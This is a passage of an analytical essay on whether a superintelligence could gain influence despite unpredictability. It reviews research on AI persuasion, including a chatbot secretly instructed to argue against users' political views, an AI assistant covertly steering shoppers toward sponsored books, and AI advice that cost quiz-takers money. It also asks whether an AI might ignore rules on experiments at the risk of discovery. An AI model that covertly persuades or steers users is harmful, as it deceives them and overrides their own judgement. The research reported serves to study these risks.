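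The calculation also fails if the bets are not independent. A thousand bets that all depend on the same election amount to one large bet, which she has a 45 per cent chance of losing. A government deciding whether to go to war can't make the decision 1,000 times, so a 55 per cent chance of being right is only slightly better than tossing a coin.

Politics includes both repeated and one-off decisions. A party asks millions of people for votes and money, so a small improvement in its methods can help many times, but it may choose a leader only once in several years.

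### Plans with room for failure

A long plan is much more likely to succeed if the planner can retry failed steps. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of success. If every step has to work the first time, the plan succeeds 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11 per cent of the time. If the planner can retry each failed step once, and the second attempt is independent of the first, each step's chance of success rises to 1 − 0.2² = 96 per cent, and the whole plan succeeds 66 per cent of the time. With two retries per step, the plan succeeds 92 per cent of the time.

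The planner is no better at predicting which steps will fail, but she only has to notice a failure and have the time and means to try again. Barak and Edelman's scepticism about "three-dimensional chess" is therefore much more convincing for a plan fixed years in advance than for one that its makers revise as they go.

Retries help less when the same obstacle defeats both attempts. If this happens after half of all first failures, and the retry has its usual 80 per cent chance after the other half, each step works 88 per cent of the time and the plan works only 28 per cent of the time. A single step that allows no retry also lowers the plan's chance of working, to 55 per cent if the other nine steps each allow one independent retry.

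### AI against expert persuaders

Persuasion is a good test of how far influence depends on prediction, because researchers can measure how much a conversation changes people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table gives the shift in opinion relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

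| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them studied their own transcripts and saw what the AI would have written in their place, but their results did not improve by a statistically significant amount. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

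The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error under 2 points. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted version. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

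AI was also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in the survey experiments reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026). None of these results required the AI to predict how a particular person would respond, because it could try many arguments in one conversation and react to the replies.

### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

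A message can't persuade people who never receive it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps. Most experiments guarantee the first step by paying people to have the conversation.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested both steps in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved support by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95 per cent interval −1.6 to 3.7). On a more sensitive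 three-question measure, the effect was small but statistically significant. Other users used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points.

The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never saw the message. But this rarity does not explain the whole difference. Users whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings for the topic received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their opinions changed no more. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

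The comparison between 1 point and 21 also somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while users might have seen the covert messages weeks before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the estimated covert effect was about three times the overall figure, but still less than a third of the open conversation's effect. These people may have differed from the others in ways that affected the result.

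Covert persuasion also made users slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company could have a larger effect by raising politics more often or arguing harder, but would then be easier to catch.

Secret influence can be much stronger when the user has already raised the subject. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked people to choose an e-book with the help of a search engine or an AI assistant. They had marked a fifth of the books, picked at random, as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 61 per cent of the time with the AI and 22 per cent with the search engine, and most did not notice the AI steering them. Shoppers want a recommendation, though, and because the sponsored books were picked at random,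 they were no worse on average than the others.

These results suggest that access to people's attention could limit a superintelligence's influence more than its skill at arguing does. Even so, in the tied election above, a 1-point gain among all voters would raise the candidate's chance of winning from 50 to 63 per cent. If only a quarter of voters used the chatbot, the chance would rise to about 53 per cent. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election than on basic income, which they chose because few people have firm views about it.

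### How long persuasion lasts

Most of the effect of one conversation fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI still led by about 1.5 points. More of an effect can survive over shorter periods. In a test by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that presented social media favourably kept about 60 per cent of its effect on opinions after three weeks.

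AI may also be better at weakening political beliefs than at strengthening them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but could not make them more confident.

A campaign may need a change of opinion to last only until polling day, so if it reaches voters late enough, it can succeed even if the effect fades. Someone who wants a population to accept a new form of government would have to keep persuading people for years. Nobody has yet shown whether repeated open conversations would maintain the effect or gradually become less effective.

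### Acting against one's own interests

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion covers only getting people to act against their own interests, so most of the results above do not test it.

Experiments that measure actions come somewhat closer. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The AI mostly got people who already supported the cause to act. In the comparison with expert persuaders, people could donate to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7, but the difference had disappeared when people received a new bonus about four and a half months later. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that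 people often donate willingly applies here too.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) tested how well an AI and paid humans could steer people towards right or wrong answers in a quiz. The people taking the quiz earned money for correct answers. In the first of the paper's two experiments, the AI was more persuasive than the humans in both directions, and its wrong advice cost people money. Like most victims of fraud, they did not knowingly choose to lose it. The study's main weakness is that the stakes were small.

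Results with money at stake also vary by topic. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI given a hidden aim with information cards that favoured the same choice. The AI made people more likely to stake a small bonus on an investment plan, but not significantly more likely to give up a bonus for a health supplement. The study had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether AI persuades better than people do. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) imitated the trust-building stage of a romance scam over a week. People complied with an AI's requests more often than with a human's, but only 22 people took part.

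The evidence counts against any general claim that the best human persuaders are near the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor think speed matters little in most tasks, but it mattered a great deal in these debates. They could dismiss slow typing as a minor human limitation. The researchers also made each debater work alone and disabled copying and pasting, which ruled out the teams and simple tools that the prediction allows. A team with a library of prepared answers might have closed much of the gap.

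When restricted to the same length and speed, current AI argued no more persuasively than excellent human debaters. This fits a more modest version of the ceiling, in which neither can get much more persuasion out of 50 words. AI's advantage would then depend on how much people are willing to read. But a tie can't establish such a limit, and nobody has tested whether AI can persuade people to make a sacrifice or do something dangerous more often than a skilled human team can.

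### Misjudged interventions and slow feedback

Anyone who wants to influence events still has to choose an action that will help, and people are often poor at this. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) compared predictions with the measured effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues. People who worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups predicted the effects no better than members of the public, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Neither group did much better than chance, as Cosmos reports in *No-one is good at judging spin*.

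Researchers can also misjudge their own interventions. Velez and colleagues piloted their covert chatbot extensively and expected nearly every user in the covert group to encounter its message. After five weeks only a third had, so they added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities for the chatbot to deliver it.

Campaigns can test messages instead of relying on their own judgement. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns had tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Suppose a campaign has ten advertisements whose true effects average 2 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and has no idea which is best. Choosing one at random gives an expected effect of 2 points. Testing each on 2,500 people and using the one that scores best raises this to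 about 3.1 points, even though the tests are noisy. A company with a popular chatbot could run such tests much faster and on many more people.

But quick tests may measure the wrong outcome. In the petition experiments, the conversations that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that most increased signing. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type. In the second study, which compared eight strategies, giving people information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but produced the fewest signatures (16.2 points), so a campaign that chose its strategy by a quick opinion survey could easily have picked it. Letting the AI combine all the strategies freely produced the most signatures (23.7 points).

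Small effects also require large experiments to detect. If about half of people support a policy, reliably detecting a 21-point shift takes about 90 people in each group, while detecting a 1-point shift takes about 39,000. A campaign can find that many voters, but there are far too few countries to test a constitution this way. Reforms to schools or pensions may take decades to show their full effects, and much else will have changed by then.

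Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such constraints also apply to AI. In their view, AI will probably have to experiment on people and organizations to learn more about how societies work, and societies will not and should not allow those experiments to expand rapidly. A superintelligence might learn more from each experiment and from historical records, but it could not get the results of a ten-year policy in a week. It might also ignore the rules on experiments, but it would risk being discovered.

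The argument from unpredictability is strongest when an actor gets only one attempt and can learn little beforehand. A general planning a coup has to judge whether other army units will join, and can't ask them all without giving the plan away. If the general is wrong, the plotters will probably be imprisoned before they can try again.
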